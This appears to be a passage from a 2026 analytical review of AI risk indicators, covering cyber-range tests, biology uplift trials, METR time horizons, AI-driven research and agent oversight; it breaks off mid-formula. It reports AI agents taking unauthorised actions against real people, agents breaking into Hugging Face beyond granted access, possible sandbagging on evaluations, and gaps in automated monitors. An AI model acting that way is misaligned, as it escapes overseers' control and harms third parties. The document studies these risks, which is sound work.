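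April to September is about five months, which is consistent with another AISI measurement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It found that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models.

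The attackers probably did not need a model that could finish The Last Ones, so their attacks do not show that these tests give five months' warning. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that their agents' tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested by the summer, got only as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, though the attackers may have used something better by September. Test scores were also rising all year, so almost any wave of attacks would have come a few months after a record score.

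The tests left out much of what made these attacks practical. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software designed for authorised security testing that lets a model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Attackers reportedly used one such framework, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October. These frameworks are a form of elicitation, whereas AISI used a simple scaffold when it measured its trend in task length.

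Cost also matters, because an attacker can try a cheaper model against more targets. A test of one model against one network cannot measure that advantage. AISI found that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try DeepSeek against 71 different companies. If each attempt had only a 2 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the attacker would have a 76 per cent chance of getting into at least one company.

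Difficulty evading detection did show up in both tests and real attacks. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, even though Astra's other scores were higher. The NCSC likewise found that the attackers' frameworks were noisy and easy to detect. The tests and attacks did not necessarily involve the same models and tools, but a jump in evasion scores would be a useful warning that real attacks were about to become harder to detect.

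After AISI's agents took unauthorised actions against real people, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to improve security, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It could resume most testing only around 1 October, after the rise in attacks had begun.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PHP, software that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces the problem to 2024, when researchers found several bugs that they thought nobody could exploit, and developers left them unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, found a way to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation.

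News of the flaw leaked before the patches came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the patches. In *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), OffSeq reports that its network of decoy servers recorded no attempts until 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches, and then recorded attempts from nine internet addresses over the first 48 hours. The apparent start of an attack therefore depends on whose sensors it reaches. OffSeq's decoys could record only attempts, because there was nothing on them to break into.

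Some real attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and had targets in four countries. But Whittaker judges that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and by December *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited damage can't settle that question, because the emergency patching may have prevented more.

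AISI had warned in April that models could find and exploit flaws on their own, so its tests gave six months' warning of this kind of event, though they could not have predicted that it would involve PHP or happen in October. The tests also measured only what a model could do for an attacker, whereas AI's clearest role in this case was to help researchers who wanted the flaws fixed. The danger came from a leak, and how great the danger was depended on how fast website owners installed the patch.

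### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with this limit, and all six every time without it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same limit would have stopped it about 3 per cent of the way through, and AISI might have recorded a failure.

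A result can also go out of date without a new model being announced. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one finished Cooling Tower. A company that tests an early version and then keeps training it needs to test it again.

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. Recognising a test can't explain the Zero Energy result, because a model can't obtain a password by pretending. Failures are harder to interpret, because we can't tell from the scores alone whether GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to solve the range or did not fully try. However, nothing in AISI's results suggests that it held back.

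Test awareness is a bigger problem when evaluators want to know what a model would choose to do. A model that believes its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in real life. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, one model stopped when it realised its target was real. A model that suspects a trap may instead behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators can look for sandbagging by checking whether a model fails tasks that are easier than others it has solved, but this check could miss a model that deliberately fails the harder tasks too.

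A test is saturated when the best models score close to 100 per cent, and it can then no longer show how much better the next model is. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks every time, even with the token limit. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software flaws, but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. Either way, the 100 per cent score was a poor guide to how the model would do against current software.

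A range can also be easier than a real network. Zorz lists several ways in which Zero Energy was:

- No person or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip part of the attack.

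The router mistake is the biggest problem for anyone who uses the result as a threshold, because AISI had not meant to test models from that starting point. But in other ways Zero Energy was harder to attack than a real company, since it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, which attackers often exploit. The models also worked alone, and AISI thinks a person guiding them could have improved the results. These differences bias the result in both directions, so nobody can convert a score on the range into a chance of success against a real company.

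### Capability is not risk

Even a perfect test would measure only capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people have to adopt a capability before it can do much harm, and defences can adapt in the meantime. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Cyber ranges set tasks of the first kind, since testers can check whether the agent obtained the password.

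The events of 2026 support much of this. For months after the April tests, observers saw record patching but no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC thinks standard security practices could have prevented nearly everything it saw in the autumn. But defences may adapt too slowly. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough.

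The usual reply is that capability is necessary for harm. If no model can help with a certain kind of attack, neither adoption nor weak defences can produce an AI-assisted version of it. Capability therefore has to come first, and the delay while people adopt it gives a test its lead time. On this view, Kapoor and colleagues have explained why capability tests can be leading indicators.

I find that reply mostly right, but only for a capability that the harm really requires.

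## Trials of what people can do with AI help

A biological attack requires someone to get results in a laboratory, and a model that answers biology questions well may not help them do that. Researchers test whether a model helps by asking people to do the work with and without AI. They usually call the difference "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it presumes an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

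A model's high test score may not mean that it helps its users much. Experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also requires hands-on skill. And if the information is easy to find online, the model adds little however well it scores. Anthropic therefore compares people who use its models with people who have only the internet.

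### How an uplift trial works

Researchers divide volunteers at random into a treatment group, which gets AI and the internet, and a control group, which gets only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The researchers should choose the outcome measure in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one looks best afterwards.

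Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it. There are three common ways to express the size of the effect:

Difference = 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points

Risk ratio = 20% / 10% = 2

Odds ratio = (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25

Even with 200 volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1 to 4, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a fourfold increase.

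### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest public trial with novices in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had almost no laboratory experience, and they received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The treatment group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

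In the trial, 4 of 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent. Written tests had also suggested that the models would help a lot. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

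The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected 2.25, which falls inside that interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect they expected. They had also expected an absolute gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial did rule out. By my calculation from the counts, the data are consistent with a gain of at most about 7 points. The tasks were much harder for both groups than the forecasters had thought.

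There were signs of a smaller benefit. Sixty-nine per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

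Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right ones, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

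That puts the success rate for the hands-on part at up to 41 per cent, instead of 21 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well have a different result.

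### The same generation of models at a desk

Models from the same period helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to about 17 per cent with AI. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies.

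On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of laboratory questions, the models averaged 61 per cent and the novices using them averaged 42 per cent, so the novices must have discarded or failed to obtain some correct answers.

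Ten of the study's participants switched between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of at random, and some questions were available online. A larger weakness is that the tasks measured roughly what a written test of the AI would, with a person passing on the answers. Four fifths of the participants with AI said it had given them direct answers to key questions. In Active Site's laboratory, participants still had much more to do after getting a correct answer.

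### Trials in system cards

AI companies have run few such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running any. In Anthropic's trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

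Anthropic's later trials have mostly involved people with more training. For its system card on Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, so the biologists did not seem to add much.

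Small groups make comparisons between models unreliable. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 fatal errors on average, compared with 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may not have been any worse, since each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over an extra day.

Scores on written tests had stopped rising by the time of Mythos 5 in June, but the result of a trial with people was more worrying. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them plant disease experts and three generalists, with specialists in using AI. Each pair designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three teams with plant disease experts. If expertise had made no difference, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance, so this is only modest evidence that the model made up for the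 generalists' lack of expertise. The trial also had no comparison group working without AI, although graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists came out slightly ahead.

| Model | Virology test (expert average 22%) | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 4.3 fatal errors per protocol; Anthropic would have considered fewer than 1.8 notable |
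| Mythos 5 | 56% | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Mythos 5.1 | 58% (updated version of the test) | Specialists marginally ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the teams apart |

A company that looked only at the middle column would have seen results that reached a warning level long ago and then stayed flat. The human trials were small and used different tasks, but they at least showed where the models still failed. For example, users who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

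### Programmers who thought they were faster

Test scores and practical effects have also diverged in programming, where models were doing well on benchmarks by early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

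The interval for that slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The trial also covered only people who knew their own projects very well and probably had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first study, AI now appeared to cut task time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent. METR considers both figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful,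 but the first trial already had some of it, according to a participant's essay, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

Other measures suggest much larger gains but are easier to get wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. If people still overestimated their speed by the same factor as in the first trial, about 1.5, they would really have been working about twice as fast. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this estimate. It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and it relies on code volume, which is only an activity measure.

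### What trials leave open

Active Site's trial was large for its kind but too small for such a rare outcome. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial had fewer than a quarter of that number. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but according to METR's account, the main obstacle to running more such trials is a shortage of skilled staff rather than money.

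A null result for novices is weak evidence about experts. An expert can recognise bad advice and has the manual skills that novices lack, so a model that is useless to a beginner might save a trained biologist months. Experts might instead gain less than novices, because they already know most of what the model can offer. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most on topics the user knew least about, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. A laboratory trial with experts could help settle this, but METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

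New models also come out faster than researchers can run trials and publish the results. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and its results appeared six months after the last session. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker written tests are still predictive. A company could then tighten the safeguards on a released model if a trial's results were worrying. That would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

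Even with unlimited funding, researchers could not ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Active Site split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them and supplied the laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and connect the steps, so the trial was easier than a real attack in these respects. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, which the trial didn't allow.

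### How far a result should move an estimate

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had no effect, such a trial would still show a significant gain up to 5 per cent of the time. These figures are enough to work out how much each result should change the view of someone who initially thought an effect of a given size and no effect were equally likely.

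| Claim about AI | Belief before | After a null result | After a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles the odds of success | 50% | 40% | 88% |
| It triples the odds of success | 50% | 22% | 94% |

A null result from this trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. The control group did slightly better, which would lower the figures in the third column somewhat further. Several people modestly lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results, which seems about right.

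A positive result would be strong evidence that AI helps novices in the laboratory, but the total risk would rise by less than their success rate. If people of the kind tested account for a share s of the risk, and AI multiplies their chance of success by u, then

New risk / old risk = 1 + s(u − 1)

If s is 20 per cent, doubling novices' success would raise the total by 20 per cent. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, which matches the formula if s is 25 per cent. The share could also grow if AI encourages people to try who otherwise would not. However, a trial without safety filters could overstate the added risk because it leaves out any protection the filters provide.

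A positive result also stays relevant longer than a null result, because later models will usually be at least as helpful as the ones in the trial. A null result applies only to the models that people used, so it becomes less informative with each new release. An official who lowered a risk estimate because of Active Site's trial should have reversed part of that change when Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models had stopped making the same mistakes.

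## Trends in AI autonomy

Uplift trials test AI as an adviser to a person doing the work, but AI agents do the work themselves, so researchers need other measures. These include how long a task an agent can complete, how much people rely on it, and how much it can do before anyone checks. Task length and reliance rose quickly in 2026 and get most of the attention. The amount an agent can do unchecked matters most for a loss of control, but companies publish very little about it.

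### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to finish as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

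p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. Suppose an agent has an h of 4 hours and a b of 1.

| Time a person needs | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

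The agent's 50 per cent horizon is four hours and its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. On the same curve, its 99 per cent horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about four hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, but the rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could delegate those fairly safely, but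 the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

### Twelve hours, give or take

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
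| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80 per cent horizon grew only 1.4-fold, so the improvement was much smaller for someone who needs an agent to succeed most of the time. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be noise, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the longer run.

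The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 11 times the lower end. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days over the long run. At that pace, the horizon would take almost two years to grow 11-fold.

The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The indicator therefore became least precise for the most capable models, which regulators most need to understand.

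The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubled the recorded time for every task would also double every horizon, so the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

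Equal growth in AI time horizons may not mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

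Forecasts based on the trend have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a prediction made in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which means eightfold growth in a year, compared with 3.6-fold growth for a doubling time of 196 days.

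*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

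### From test tasks to daily work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack. Its earlier research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) uses work by the company's own staff to estimate how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

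| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code that serves finished models to users.

OpenAI explained how it makes such estimates in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents failed those tasks more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

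Fitting METR's type of curve to the table, with each band placed at its logarithmic midpoint, gives a rough time horizon for real work at OpenAI. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The exact numbers are unreliable because each curve is fitted to just two points and the 80 per cent values are extrapolated well beyond the data. But they suggest that agents were completing many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

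*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, using an index of general capability, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation adds its own errors, and part of the gap is a difference in definitions, because OpenAI's figures exclude tasks that agents finished with help. Even so, anyone who uses METR's chart to estimate how much real work agents can take over is likely to overestimate it badly.

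### How much people use agents

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users in November.

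These figures measure exposure, so they would help an analyst turn a count of incidents into a rate, but they show little about how closely people supervise the agents. A ratio of 3.1 could mean one agent running for 25 hours or 25 agents running for an hour each, and an agent that runs for 25 hours has far more time to go wrong before anyone checks on it.

How often people step in is a better clue to how long agents work without human input. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A fall in that share might mean that agents need less help, but it would also mean less supervision, because people see what an agent is doing when they intervene. OpenAI's staff are seeking less help from one another too. Researchers now post fewer technical questions for their colleagues, and one support team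 has stopped holding office hours because agents do the troubleshooting.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that people outside the AI companies increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. AISI has also studied 177,000 agent tools, the programs that let agents read or change other systems. A count of tools can show what developers have built for agents to do, but the danger from a payment tool also depends on whose account the agent can reach and whether anyone has to approve the payment.

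### AI that does AI research

AI research is a special case because it produces better AI. If agents speed up the research, the next agents may speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, describes the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

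Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into categories, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, and "led" is the level just below it, at which AI does most of the work and people supervise.

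Claude was therefore both the subject of the measurement and the judge. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into categories. If every category counts equally, splitting "monitor experiments" into ten categories while leaving "choose what to research" as one would raise the share that Claude leads, even if the work itself stayed the same.

Definitions matter even more if the number triggers a response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If "substantially automated" means that AI leads the work, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold in August. If it means that AI at least collaborates, Anthropic had passed the threshold long before, since that share was over 90 per cent. They also propose tracking researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them, but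 such impressions can be wrong, as with the programmers who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, supports Anthropic's claim that something important has changed. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

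Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. They would also have found the acceleration hard to detect, because it becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from a jump with Mythos.

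Faster research mainly cuts lead time, because models get from an early-warning threshold to the dangerous level sooner. It does not by itself make any agent harder to stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company published its September figures.

### Ability, use and unchecked authority

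People often group all these figures together as "autonomy", but they cover three different things.

| | Meaning | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What an agent can do | Time horizon; success rate on real tasks |
| Use | How much work agents do | Hours run; spending |
| Unchecked authority | What an agent can do before a person or a separate system could stop it | Share of risky actions that nothing checks; time until someone notices a problem |

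Anthropic's 26 per cent figure depends on whether Claude can lead a task, whether staff let it, and how closely they supervise it. "Supervise" could mean anything from checking every step to glancing at the result.

Suppose one company has 1,000 agents writing code, and a programmer has to approve every change before it takes effect. Another has ten agents that can move the company's money without approval. The first company has 100 times as many agents, but the second has given its agents more unchecked authority, and a single error there could be much harder to reverse.

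Unchecked authority is most directly relevant to loss of control because it covers the access and safeguard steps on the way to a catastrophe. Ability also matters, since an agent that can't finish a long task probably can't carry out a long escape. Use mainly measures activity. More use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong, but use can grow enormously while people still approve every important action.

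A good measure of an agent's authority would cover what the agent could reach if it tried, as well as what it has permission to use. Agents can take access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's data on oversight come closest to such a measure. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

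Checking a month's billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours, so Anthropic would need some 17,000 full-time reviewers. The automated monitors are therefore the main check, and people see only what the monitors flag. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses it. To show which, Anthropic would also need to publish how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

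OpenAI provides less direct evidence of how much authority its agents have. The company says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. But the amount of text is a poor measure of authority, since an agent can delete a database with one short command.

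OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that its managers still had control. On 20 July, they shut down the service that ran the agents' training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. They also paused, for two weeks, one type of training on the latest models intended for release. On 7 August, they restricted the Astra model further after early signs of critical cyber capabilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so a regulator who watched only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.

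### Do longer horizons raise the risk?

An agent with a longer horizon can carry out plans with more steps, including harmful ones. Its operators will probably also give it longer assignments and check it less often. Agents work several times faster than people, so operators have less time to step in than the length of the horizon. An agent six times as fast as a person would need two hours for a task that takes a person 12.

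On the other hand, an agent that can complete long tasks may also make fewer of the mistakes that cause accidents. Better models can make better monitors too. Three quantities show how these effects combine:

Expected harm = N × q × d

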